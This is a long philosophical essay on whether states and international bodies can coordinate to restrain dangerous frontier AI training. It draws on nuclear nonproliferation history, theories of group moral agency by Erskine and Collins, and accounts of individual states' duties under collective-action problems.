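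In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) puts the number at nine, with about 12,200 warheads between them in January 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Only North Korea built a bomb after joining. The treaty looks like a considerable success, though American security guarantees also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

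The inspectors have had mixed results. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while they were visiting its declared sites, and its full extent was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity, which many members have accepted. In the early 1990s, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's board also found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005 and again in 2025. Inspections can therefore reveal that a state is cheating without giving other governments a way to stop it.

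The treaty is now under strain. Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) reports that the treaty's 191 members failed in May 2026 to agree on a final document, for the third review in a row. Such a document needs unanimous approval, which members last reached in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already weakened the text considerably. Geo News reports that they removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which limited their arsenals until it expired in February 2026.

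Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says the conference deadlocked over Iran, while Jiji Press mentions disagreements about disarmament. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The unequal duties probably make agreement harder, because states without nuclear weapons accept inspections while those with the largest arsenals have no agreed limits. Similarly, the poor players in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment wouldn't make up for what the rich held back.

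But the treaty remains in force. A deadlocked conference doesn't release any member from its promise not to build a bomb, and the IAEA's inspections don't depend on the conference. States can therefore restrain themselves together for decades even if they can agree on little else, as long as they made the central decision in advance.

### What three treaties can prove

These treaties show that the world's states can sometimes coordinate. But governments reached an agreement in all three cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments succeed when they try. For that, we would also need to count failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, and both countries built thousands of weapons. That case may be closer to AI than any of the three treaties, because two rivals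 would have had to give up a technology that each thought might decide the contest between them.

The compliance records have a similar problem, because states tend to join treaties that require what they were willing to do anyway, as Barrett's models of environmental agreements predict. The NPT's good record among its members comes partly from countries that never seriously considered building a bomb, while three of the countries that most wanted one did not join. If Norway or Kenya signed a treaty against dangerous frontier training and complied with it, we would learn little about what the United States or China would do.

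The sceptic can therefore accept the history and still doubt that states will control AI. But the third premise of the sceptical argument is that states *can't* coordinate, and anyone who defends it has to explain how AI differs from the cases in which they did.

### Whether AI is harder or easier

Speed is one plausible difference. Governments took years to negotiate each of these treaties, and discovered some of the breaches years after they began. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a state that cheated for as long as Iraq did could develop several generations of AI before anyone noticed.

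AI is also worth much more commercially. Few companies expected to profit from anthrax, and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had substitutes. A frontier model that is dangerous in one respect may also write software, help with medical research and earn its developer billions of dollars. Restraint would therefore have powerful opponents in every country that hosts a leading company. States can also use the same model for civilian and military purposes, so they may see giving it up as a security risk.

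Progress in AI is hard to observe too. Scientists can measure traces of CFC-11 in the air from another country, and enriching uranium takes specialised equipment. But inspectors looking at a data centre from outside couldn't tell whether its computers were training a dangerous model or serving customers. Some advances are better algorithms, which a researcher can carry in her head. In these respects AI resembles biology, where the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

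But only a small number of companies can train the most capable models, and most are in the United States and China. An agreement would need the consent of far fewer governments than the Montreal Protocol did, although each would be harder to replace. If only two or three states have to stop, negotiators can also address each one's concerns in detail, which is hardly possible with 191 states.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Large training projects need thousands of these chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips, as the IAEA's inspectors do with nuclear material. Because the supply is so concentrated, members could also refuse to sell chips to states that stay out, a penalty like Montreal's.

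The strength of this comparison depends on what developers need to build dangerous systems. If they need an enormous data centre, AI is more like nuclear weapons, and inspections have a reasonable chance of working. If better algorithms let a small team build such systems with ordinary equipment, AI becomes more like biological weapons, and controlling the chip supply won't help much.

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead, and China is building its own chip industry to escape the restrictions. A threat to withhold chips is weaker against a country that already can't buy them. To use the chip supply as the Montreal Protocol used trade, the United States would have to be willing to sell China chips in return for verified restraint, and to make the offer before China no longer needed them.

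## Which international bodies and coalitions could bear duties

An exchange of chips for verified restraint would need somebody to decide whether each state had kept its side of the deal. A, B and C could set up a council to do this, and the council could have duties of its own if it was an agent. No such council exists for frontier AI, but governments have older bodies, such as the UN Security Council, and they announced several new initiatives between September and November 2026. Toni Erskine and Stephanie Collins agree that some groups of states can have duties, but disagree about how organised a group has to be, and so about whether informal coalitions qualify.

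### Two tests

Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, asks which groups are "institutional moral agents", meaning groups that can have duties and deserve blame in their own right. She requires five things:

- an identity that is more than the sum of the members' identities
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a policy different from the positions of some or all of its members
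- mechanisms for turning the group's decisions into actions
- an identity that lasts over time
- a conception of itself as a unit, so that it isn't a group only in the eyes of outsiders

A group can meet these conditions to different degrees. Even a group that meets them all has a particular duty only if other agents and its circumstances leave it free enough to do what the duty requires. Erskine thinks that most states and many intergovernmental organisations, including the UN, qualify.

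Collins sets only three conditions for a group: members committed to its procedure, decisions distinct from the members' own, and actions that count as the group's. She illustrates the last condition with a biology teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it because the state has put it on the curriculum. The teaching is his own action, but we can't explain it without mentioning the state's decision. His commitment to the state's procedure can have exceptions, and he may have made it under pressure. Collins doesn't require the group to last, so friends who spend one afternoon together at the beach can meet the conditions.

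For a group to have duties, its procedure must also let members raise moral reasons, and the group must have the minimal resources to deliberate about them. Collins compares a group that fails this condition to a committee whose rules stop it from considering anything outside its remit, so it can't act on a moral objection that a member raises. She suggests that Swaziland (now Eswatini) and North Korea may be states of this kind. The rulers of such a state could still have a duty to change how it makes decisions.

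Neither philosopher was writing about AI. Applied to six candidates, their conditions give these results:

| | How it decides | Erskine's test | Collins's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single state, such as the United States or China | Through its government, legislature and courts | Passes | Passes |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Probably passes | Passes |
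| An agency like the IAEA | Mostly by majority vote of a board | Passes | Passes |
| Signatories of the September 2026 call | No procedure for further decisions | Fails | Fails |
| US–China AI dialogue | Only when both governments agree | Fails | Fails so far, but could pass |
| The international community | No procedure | Fails | Fails |

A body that passes the test can have some duties, but not necessarily a duty to control frontier AI, because it may not be able to.

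### A commander who was nobody's first choice

Erskine and Collins disagree most sharply about coalitions of the willing. These are groups of states that choose to act together in a particular crisis, outside the control of any formal organisation they belong to. The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 is an example.

Erskine argues that such coalitions fail four of her five conditions. People care about exactly which states have joined, which suggests that a coalition has little identity beyond its members. The members negotiate, but they can't make a decision that binds a member who disagrees. Each member carries out its own decisions or chooses to follow a leader. And because the coalition doesn't exist before the crisis, it can't have had a duty to respond to that crisis. Coalitions easily meet the remaining condition, since their members openly present themselves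 as acting together.

In *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?*, Collins (2014) imagines that the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey form a coalition to intervene in Syria and have to agree on an officer to lead it.

| | United States | Saudi Arabia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | General Washington | General Riyadh | General Ankara |
| Second choice | General Texas | General Texas | General Texas |
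| Last choice | Riyadh or Ankara | Washington or Ankara | Washington or Riyadh |

The three governments negotiate, but none changes its preferences. Since they need a consensus, they grudgingly settle on General Texas. He gives badly thought-out orders that kill many soldiers and civilians, as the governments could have foreseen.

Each state can truthfully say that it would have chosen somebody else if deciding alone. Collins concludes that the coalition made the decision and is to blame for it. We could punish the coalition by reforming, dismantling or publicly shaming it. She thinks penalizing the individual states would be inappropriate, because the need for agreement left each of them so little choice.

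That last claim goes too far. The appointment needed everyone's consent, so any of the three could have blocked it. Collins says each faced a choice between General Texas and nothing, but nothing may be better than a commander who is likely to get civilians killed. So even if the coalition is to blame, its members may be too. Erskine allows for this when she says that agents at different levels can be responsible for the same events. If members could not share the blame, two governments that negotiated a weak standard for testing AI models could each escape it by pointing to the negotiations.

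### Whether bargaining is a way of deciding

Erskine accepts that coalitions deliberate, but she calls their way of doing it "informal". Collins goes through what this could mean.

It might mean that members have no legal obligation to obey the result. Collins replies that an account of which groups can be responsible should guide the law, so the law can't settle the question. It might mean that members aren't committed in practice, but she thinks coalition partners are about as committed as we can expect the members of any group to be. Or it might mean that the outcome isn't fixed by what the members wanted at the start, since the same opening positions can lead to different bargains. But nobody could work out the exact wording of a law from what each member of a parliament wants it to say either, and Erskine still counts states as agents.

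This is a good reply to Erskine, but the case of General Texas is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a buyer offers €300,000 for a house, the seller asks for €340,000, and they settle on €320,000. Each can truthfully say that the price would have been different if she had set it alone, but few people would conclude that they have formed an agent. Collins's later example of the two drivers also suggests that people whose decisions depend on each other may still be deciding separately.

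Once the buyer has paid and the seller has handed over the keys, they have nothing left to decide together. But because the coalition put General Texas in charge, Saudi and Turkish troops may later follow an order from him that their own governments would never have given. In that case, the bargaining has created a procedure that can bind a member who disagrees, which Erskine said coalitions lack. If Turkey instead withdraws its troops whenever it dislikes an order, Erskine is right about this coalition.

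Bargaining can be a decision procedure when members need a common answer and treat it as settled even if they dislike it. We can tell whether they treat it as settled only from how they act over time, so a joint statement at a summit isn't enough evidence.

UN negotiations on cyber security show that rival states can agree on norms, though it can take over a decade. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express, a group of government experts first met in 2004, and in 2015 the talks produced 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks deadlocked. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

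On Collins's account, a deadlocked group can still have a decision-making procedure, as a hung jury does. But a body that needs a decade to agree might be an agent and still have no duty to contain a new danger from AI, because it couldn't act in time.

### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council has formal rules for making decisions. Five of its 15 members are permanent: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. A resolution needs nine votes to pass and, except on procedural matters, fails if any permanent member votes against it. Under the UN Charter, all UN members must carry out the Council's decisions.

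Collins quotes the international relations scholar Chris Brown, who objects that these rules don't make the Council a moral agent. Brown says that when the Council authorises something, its members are making political judgements "based on calculations of interest", not exercising moral judgement as a body. He adds that because of the veto, the Council will often "simply be unable to act".

Both leading AI powers have a veto in the UN Security Council, so the Council could not order either of them to stop training AI systems without that state's consent. The Indian Express reports that in the Council chamber in the autumn of 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. An American veto of such an order therefore looks very likely.

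Collins replies that other agents face constraints like these too. A person relies on her future self to carry out what she decides now. She has desires that stop her from considering moral reasons, she was brought up by other people, and she often can't act. If such constraints ruled out agency, no human being would be an agent. Collins adds that states also depend on their members in these ways, in response to the possible objection that the Council is more constrained than a person.

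The comparison with states is more convincing than the one with individuals, because a state also has to act through ministries, parties and regions that want different things. A person's future self may be lazy, but doesn't have separate aims as a rival government does. Collins adds that a veto lets a state block a decision but doesn't guarantee that the Council will permit what the state wants.

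The Council has also made decisions that some of its members opposed, as Erskine's second condition requires. In November 1990, for example, it authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, although Cuba and Yemen voted against and China abstained. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so among themselves they work more like a coalition that has to bargain.

Suppose that 14 members of the Security Council vote to halt a dangerous kind of training and the United States vetoes the resolution. Brown would say that the Council was unable to act. But a veto is one of the ways the Council makes decisions, just as a vote in parliament is one of the ways a state does. By this reasoning, the Council refused to order the halt and could be to blame for refusing. The 14 states that did what they should needn't share that blame, because blame for the Council is distinct from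 blame for its members.

Brown's remark about interests doesn't show that the Security Council lacks moral agency, at least on Collins's account, which requires only that members may bring moral reasons into the discussion and that the body can deliberate about them. Delegates do this all the time, even if they then vote for other reasons. The Council could have duties even if it is selfish, just as a selfish person who ignores moral arguments still has them.

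Some of the Council's duties also arise from its earlier decisions. Anthony Lang, whom Collins cites, argues that the Council was responsible for the fall of Srebrenica because it had created safe havens without protecting them. The veto can't excuse this, since the permanent members had let the resolutions creating the havens pass. The Council could put a serious AI incident on its agenda and question the people involved, because these are procedural decisions, which no state can veto. So it could have a duty to examine an incident like the Hugging Face breach even if it couldn't have a duty to stop the training behind it.

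### Inspectors and experts

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution he wants for AI to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). No state has a veto at the IAEA. A board of 35 states makes most of its important decisions by majority vote, and permanent staff carry them out, so the agency passes both Erskine's test and Collins's. It can also reach findings that permanent members of the Security Council oppose. Its 2025 finding against Iran passed by 19 votes to 3, although China and Russia voted against it.

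The IAEA's abilities limit its duties. It can inspect only where states have agreed to let it in, and it can't make them stop anything. It can have a duty to inspect competently and report honestly, but not a duty to prevent every state from building a bomb. The same would be true of an AI agency with similar powers.

Several scholars whom Collins discusses doubt that intergovernmental organisations matter much. Gareth Evans says that they can decide only if their members agree, and act only if their members deliver. Frances Harbour studied six humanitarian interventions and found that states did not base their decisions on such an organisation's evaluation in any of them. Harbour's finding gives reason to worry that governments would not follow an AI body's advice, but it is evidence about whether these organisations have influence, not about whether they are agents. An organisation can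 have a duty to give good advice even if states ignore it, just as a doctor has that duty to patients who ignore her.

Collins thinks the critics overlook what states gain by agreeing in advance on how they will decide. Without such an agreement, the United States and China would have to negotiate every time they needed to judge whether a model was too dangerous. If both had joined an agency whose board voted on these questions, the board could reach a finding that one of them disliked. That finding would be the agency's decision, and the agency could be to blame if it was careless.

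The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence already assesses evidence about AI, but it can't inspect anything. It has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly asked it to inform policy without prescribing it. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September 2026. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) adds that the panel saw the Hugging Face breach as a sign that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

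The panel adopts reports as a body, so it is plausibly an agent and could have a duty to warn governments clearly. This wouldn't be a duty of the states that set up the panel, because its members are scientists serving in a personal capacity. Those states could, however, have a duty to listen to the panel's warnings.

### What the signatories have promised

The September call commits its signatories to very little. In the text that the President of Finland published, they "welcome" recent initiatives and "call for" new measures. They commit to no deadlines and don't provide for meetings, votes or staff. The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the call remained open to others. Hindustan Times notes that Britain and France weren't among them, and that the signatories left the capability thresholds for later negotiation.

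Suppose Kenya's government thinks a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold and Germany's thinks it hasn't. Each government can decide what to do, but the signatories can't reach a decision as a group. They therefore fail Collins's test as well as Erskine's.

The signatories also write that "we must address these risks and strengthen oversight", just after saying that industry, governments and society must act. If this "we" covers all of them, the statement is the kind of claim Lawford-Smith criticises. The numbered requests that follow do not have this problem.

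A coalition can achieve much without being an agent. Erskine notes that people also use "coalition of the willing" for campaigns to change international norms, such as the 1990s campaign against landmines. It led to a 1997 treaty that most states have since joined, although the United States, China and Russia have not. The September signatories could also campaign for a treaty, but one without the leading AI powers would not cover most frontier training.

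On 9 November 2026, French President Macron held an online meeting of governments and technology companies. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the French presidency, developers committed to sharing information about known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are supposed to cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

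These commitments are voluntary, but they depend less on group agency than a joint halt does. OpenAI can build a way to switch off its own model whether or not Microsoft does the same. Each company is an agent and has made a promise, so each can have a duty to keep it. The governments agreed on less. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which suggests that they had not committed themselves to a common procedure.

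Later that month the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. An editorial in The National, an Emirati newspaper, describes it as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies, AI infrastructure, supply chains, software and knowledge. Its aim differs from that of the September call. Better security could keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands, but a state with closely guarded data centres can still develop AI as fast as it likes.

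The declaration does bring the United States into a group of states with a stated common purpose. If that group came to control access to advanced chips, it might be able to put pressure on others. For now, the signatories share the aim of protecting the technology, and nothing in the editorial suggests that they have set up a body to decide when to hold it back. The United Arab Emirates also signed the September call, so it belongs both to a coalition that wants AI under control and to one that wants it secure. It could consistently support both aims, but its membership of one coalition is little evidence of what it would do for the other.

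### The United States and China

A coalition of the United States and China would have the fewest members to organise and the most frontier training to control. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November.

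The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

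A channel lets each government pass on information, which is different from making a decision. The governments also need to agree on when to use it. The Tribune compares it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's systems but did no damage, officials might disagree in good faith about whether they had to report it.

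Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate so that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had previously insisted that regulation would help China to win the AI race.

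Bessent also said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Before anyone could monitor it, the two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do.

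It's hard to find a group decision in these announcements. The friends at the beach could all say that they were having pizza. If American and Chinese officials can't point to the same list of guardrails, each government can carry out only its own idea of what they agreed. They may have settled more in private, and the announcements could lead to a more definite agreement. Three days before the meeting, however, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

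Two governments that decide only by agreement can never meet Erskine's second condition, because neither can be outvoted. They could meet Collins's if they negotiated a definition of an incident, told their officials to apply it and kept to it even when it was inconvenient. The pair could then have a duty of its own, such as revising the definition if it no longer covered dangerous cases. Until then, each government can have a duty to keep its own promise to report incidents.

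Two states can also create a body that doesn't need both governments to agree on every decision. The United States and Canada did this in 1909 with the International Joint Commission, which handles disputes over the waters along their border. Each country has three of the six commissioners, and a majority can decide, so three commissioners from one country need only one vote from the other. This works partly because commissioners are supposed to act impartially rather than follow their governments' instructions. The United States and China trust each other far less, but they could try a similar body for a narrow question, such as whether a reported incident meets the agreed definition.

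### The world's states together

The international community fails both tests because the world's states have never agreed on a way to decide as one. Erskine says such an amorphous group seems incapable of unified, purposeful action. She finds it worrying that Kofi Annan, as UN secretary-general, called the international community "guilty of sins of omission" over the Rwandan genocide. If we blame a group that can't act, we may overlook the bodies that could have acted and fail to learn what went wrong.

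The obvious candidate for a procedure is the UN General Assembly. All 193 UN member states have a vote in it, and its decisions need only a majority, or two thirds on important questions. It has made decisions about AI, such as setting up the scientific panel. But apart from internal matters like the UN's budget, most of its resolutions are recommendations, which states don't commit to following when they join the UN. So the member states don't meet Collins's first condition for most of what frontier AI would require.

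The General Assembly itself may still be an agent with duties. It could have a duty to open negotiations on an AI institution, which it can do by voting, but not to halt AI training in the United States, which it has no way of doing. If it failed to open negotiations, we could blame the Assembly without claiming that the world's states had failed as a group.

Brown says that no body acts for the society of states as a whole. Collins agrees, but she thinks this is because the society of states isn't an agent, not because UN bodies aren't agents. In her view, nobody can act on behalf of something that isn't an agent. This seems doubtful. A guardian can act on behalf of a newborn baby, who can't yet make decisions or have duties. A UN agency might similarly act on behalf of all the world's states by protecting their common interest in keeping AI under control. The agency would then have a duty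 to do its job well, but this wouldn't give the world's states a duty as a group, just as the guardian's duties aren't the baby's.

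## What each state owes when no body can act for all

A UN agency might one day act for all states, but A, B and C have no such body and decide separately. Suppose A is willing to stop the dangerous training, B is undecided and C refuses. The danger remains unless all three stop. Several philosophers have considered what members of a group owe in situations like this, and their accounts imply different immediate duties for A.

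### Setting up an organisation

Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that when only an organised group could do something valuable and no such group exists, each individual has a duty to organise. Each must take steps towards forming a group agent, which will then have the duty to act. If beachgoers can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain, each of them must help organise the others.

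On this view, A should start organising now. It could send B draft rules for a council, offer to host a meeting and invite C despite C's refusal. It needn't stop its own training yet. Collins adds in *Beyond Individualism* that people have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. So A should also say publicly that it would stop training if B and C did.

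A could do everything right in setting up a council and then lose the vote on stopping the training. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, objects that members can't have a duty to ensure that a new group agent acts well, because that agent makes its own decisions. Collins can accept this, since on her account only the council would have the duty to stop the training everywhere.

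Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, raises a harder problem for Collins. Suppose the beachgoers are all so lazy that none would respond to a call for help. Each would achieve nothing by trying to organise the others, so it's hard to see why any of them would have a duty to try. Yet something has clearly gone wrong if the swimmer drowns. Collins could reply that a beachgoer rarely knows how lazy the others are until she asks them. This is a good reply about B, which might respond to a serious proposal, but it is less convincing about C if C has already turned down the same proposal five times.

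In *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism*, Wringe derives the duty to organise from a duty of the group. He limits it to cases where failure would lead to many significant violations of basic rights, because a duty not to litter pavements shouldn't commit anyone to creating a world state. An AI catastrophe would easily be serious enough to meet this condition.

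Wringe also thinks members have some duty to do their part in any pattern of actions that would fulfil the group's duty, though other considerations can outweigh this individual duty. So A would have some duty to stop training even while C refuses. Aas sees no reason to accept even a weak duty to do something pointless.

### Acting together without an organisation

Schwenkenbecher thinks people can have a shared duty before they organise. In one of her examples, five passers-by see a car crash, and none could save the driver alone. Two secure the site, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. She compares joint action to a dance, which we can't fully describe by listing what each dancer does, even though the two dancers haven't become a new agent. She doubts that all of humanity can act jointly, though smaller groups within it may be able to. Three governments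 that talk every week should find acting jointly much easier.

On Schwenkenbecher's account, each member has to contribute until it has reason to believe that the group has reached the goal or that the others won't contribute what is needed. C's refusal can therefore release A from its duty to stop, but not immediately. If A could persuade C, it has to try, within reasonable limits. She adds that people usually need to communicate with the others before they have good reason to give up on them, so a speech by C's president to voters at home probably isn't enough.

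If A can't persuade C, it may have a duty to pursue the next best outcome. A bystander who knows that nobody will help her overpower an attacker can still call the police. Similarly, A could ask B to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, or to join it in refusing to sell chips to C, even though neither step would end the danger.

B's indecision creates another difficulty. If A and B each promise, "I will stop if you stop," both can keep their promises without stopping. Schwenkenbecher adopts the philosopher Robert Goodin's solution, in which each also promises to stop if the other is *willing* to stop in return. B's first promise shows that it is willing, so A's second promise commits A to stopping. B's first promise then commits B to stopping too. In practice, A should offer to stop once B has made a matching commitment, rather than wait for B to stop first. This solution doesn't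 help with C, which has promised nothing.

Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, summarise Schwenkenbecher's later work on "we-reasoning". A government that we-reasons asks what it and the other governments should do together and then works out its own part, whereas in ordinary reasoning it asks what it should do in response to the others.

This can make a difference even when nobody is tempted to cheat. Suppose A and B must each order monitoring equipment without knowing what the other has ordered. One system would detect nearly all violations and the other only half, and neither works unless both states use it. If A expects B to order the worse system, A should order it too, and the same is true for B. So two sensible governments, each acting on what it expects the other to do, could end up with the worse system. If they instead ask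 what they should do together, they will both order the better one.

We-reasoning is riskier when somebody refuses to cooperate. The best thing for A, B and C to do together is to stop, but it doesn't follow that A should stop while C continues. In her 2019 book, Collins says members of a coalition should do their part on the presumption that the others will do theirs, whereas members of an unorganised group should do the best they can given what they expect from the others. C doesn't share the goal of stopping, so A needn't presume that C will stop. But if B comes to share the goal, A and B should we-reason about what the two of them can do.

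In a passage that Vuko Andrić quotes in the same volume, Schwenkenbecher also says that people have no shared duty if they reasonably disagree about which joint option is best and so can't agree on what to do. If A wants a halt and B wants a licensing system, each for good reasons, they might have no shared duty to do either. Governments that wanted to avoid a duty could then keep finding new grounds for disagreement. But she limits this exception to complications that willing agents can't easily resolve, so A and B would at least have to try to settle their differences.

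### Being ready to join in

Aas thinks each member's readiness to act matters most. He criticises Lawford-Smith's rule that members should do their part unless they reasonably believe the others won't. Suppose that only the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula can remove him, that none can do it alone, and that surveillance prevents them from plotting. Each guard thinks the others may well be decent, so he can't reasonably believe they would refuse to help, and Lawford-Smith's rule requires him to start the attack. But the consequences for him would be horrible if nobody joined in, so Aas finds it implausible that he has this duty. In Aas's view, each guard instead has to be ready to do his part if he becomes sufficiently confident that the others will do theirs.

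In a second version, some of the guards would lose their nerve if an attack began. Aas thinks these guards violate a duty even if no attack comes, while the guards who are ready have done everything they owe.

On this account, A must be prepared to stop training once it is confident enough that B and C will, though it needn't stop right away. Being prepared can take a lot of work. Aas points out that a diner who owes money at a cash-only restaurant has to be willing to pay in cash. Similarly, if A can stop its companies only by passing a law, it has to be willing to pass one. And if B can't find out that A is ready unless A says so, A has to be willing to say so.

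B's reason for being undecided also matters. If B is willing to stop but isn't yet sure the others will, it may be doing what it should. If B hasn't decided whether it would stop even if the others did, it isn't ready, and so is already violating a duty. C is clearly violating one, unless it is unable to stop.

Aas takes that exception seriously. One of his cases is the failure of the great powers to stop German aggression before the Second World War, when the League of Nations was too weak to coordinate them. He suggests that some of them may have been unable to do their part because of domestic political problems. If so, their inaction was very bad but not wrong. C's government could make the same excuse if it had no control over its companies, but not if C's parliament had voted to let them continue.

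A weakness of this account is that readiness is easy to fake. When C is certain to refuse, A can announce that it would stop if everyone else did, knowing that it will never have to. A law that already lets A's government close data centres would be much better evidence of readiness.

### Caring enough

*Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) describes three people who have been polluting a lake with the solvent they use to paint their boats. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop. Suppose each knows the other two will refuse, and the fish would die slightly faster if only one person stopped. Then none of the three has any reason to stop, and each may even have an obligation not to. But Björnsson thinks they still share an obligation to save the fish.

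He explains this by arguing that an agent has an obligation to do something if caring as much as morality can reasonably require would ensure, in a normal way, that the agent did it. If all three people cared enough about the fish, each would know that the others were likely to stop, and they would save the fish.

For A, this means looking for information about the danger and the other governments, and acting on it when it can. A should find out tomorrow what is holding B back and why C refuses. It might also find that stopping alone would do harm. If A's engineers would move to C and work under weaker safety rules, A's halt would make things worse, like the solitary change that kills the fish faster.

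In another version of the case, each person stops polluting only to avoid doing wrong herself, and expects the fish to die anyway. Since all three stop, the fish survive. Björnsson concludes that people can fulfil a shared obligation without trying to act together. Three governments could end the dangerous training in the same way, but each would probably be tempted to resume if it couldn't check whether the others had stopped.

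If A reasonably believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing, none of these four accounts requires it to stop now, but each requires it to do something in the meantime.

| | What A must do tomorrow | When A must stop its own training |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | Propose an organisation and signal that it is willing to coordinate | When the organisation requires it |
| Schwenkenbecher | Try to persuade B and C, and look for the next best outcome | Unless it has good reason to believe that B or C won't stop |
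| Aas | Be ready to stop, and take the steps that this requires | When it is confident enough that B and C will stop |
| Björnsson | Find out what would help and respond to what it learns | When proper concern for the danger would lead it to |

These accounts also differ in how much initiative they require. A government reluctant to approach other states could meet its duty under Björnsson's or Aas's account for a while by studying the problem and preparing a law, but under Collins's or Schwenkenbecher's it would have to approach B and C quickly. Since B is undecided and might be persuaded, A has good reason to approach it quickly whichever account is correct.

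### Whether the explanation goes in a circle

Some philosophers explain the duties of unorganised groups by the duties of their members. Roughly, A, B and C have a duty to stop because each must be ready to do its part, and they would probably stop if each were ready. Andrić asks why they should be ready to stop together rather than do something else together. Answering that they have a duty to stop would be circular, because that is the duty we are trying to explain.

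He considers three other answers and finds problems with all of them:

- **Stopping would have the best results.** But groups aren't always required to do what is best. A, B and C might do even more good by also giving half of their AI budgets to malaria research, without having a duty to do so.
- **Stopping is what matters most morally.** Andrić thinks that this either means the states have a duty to stop, which is circular, or remains unclear.
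- **Stopping is what they would have a duty to do under certain conditions, such as if they were organised.** But that doesn't explain why they should bring those conditions about. If someone makes a promise, she has a duty to keep it, but this gives her no reason to make the promise in the first place.

Björnsson answers a similar charge of circularity against his own account by saying that it explains obligations to act by requirements to be sensitive to certain reasons. This avoids explaining a duty by that same duty, but it leaves open why states should be especially concerned about dangerous training.

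A better reply uses Aas's method, which is to ask whether the reasons for a joint action also give each member a reason to be ready for it. In this case they do, because the training threatens people's lives and a joint halt would protect them while imposing only a bearable burden. Each member's reason doesn't depend on the group having a duty, and it doesn't imply that A must always do what is best. Most people accept a duty to prevent grave harm when the burden is moderate, but don't think they must do as much good as they can.

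So the worry about circularity doesn't seem to threaten the members' duties. It is more awkward for philosophers who also want the group to have a duty, because the danger already explains what each government has to do. Wringe avoids the circle by explaining the members' duties through the group's duty, but he then needs a separate argument for the group's duty, which he bases on people's rights.

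Andrić also notes that philosophers have traditionally held that moral duties concern actions, not thoughts or dispositions. We can decide to say that the earth is flat, but we can't simply decide to believe it. Duties to we-reason, be ready or care conflict with this tradition more obviously than duties to organise. The problem is less serious for states, since a government gets ready through actions such as drafting laws and training inspectors.

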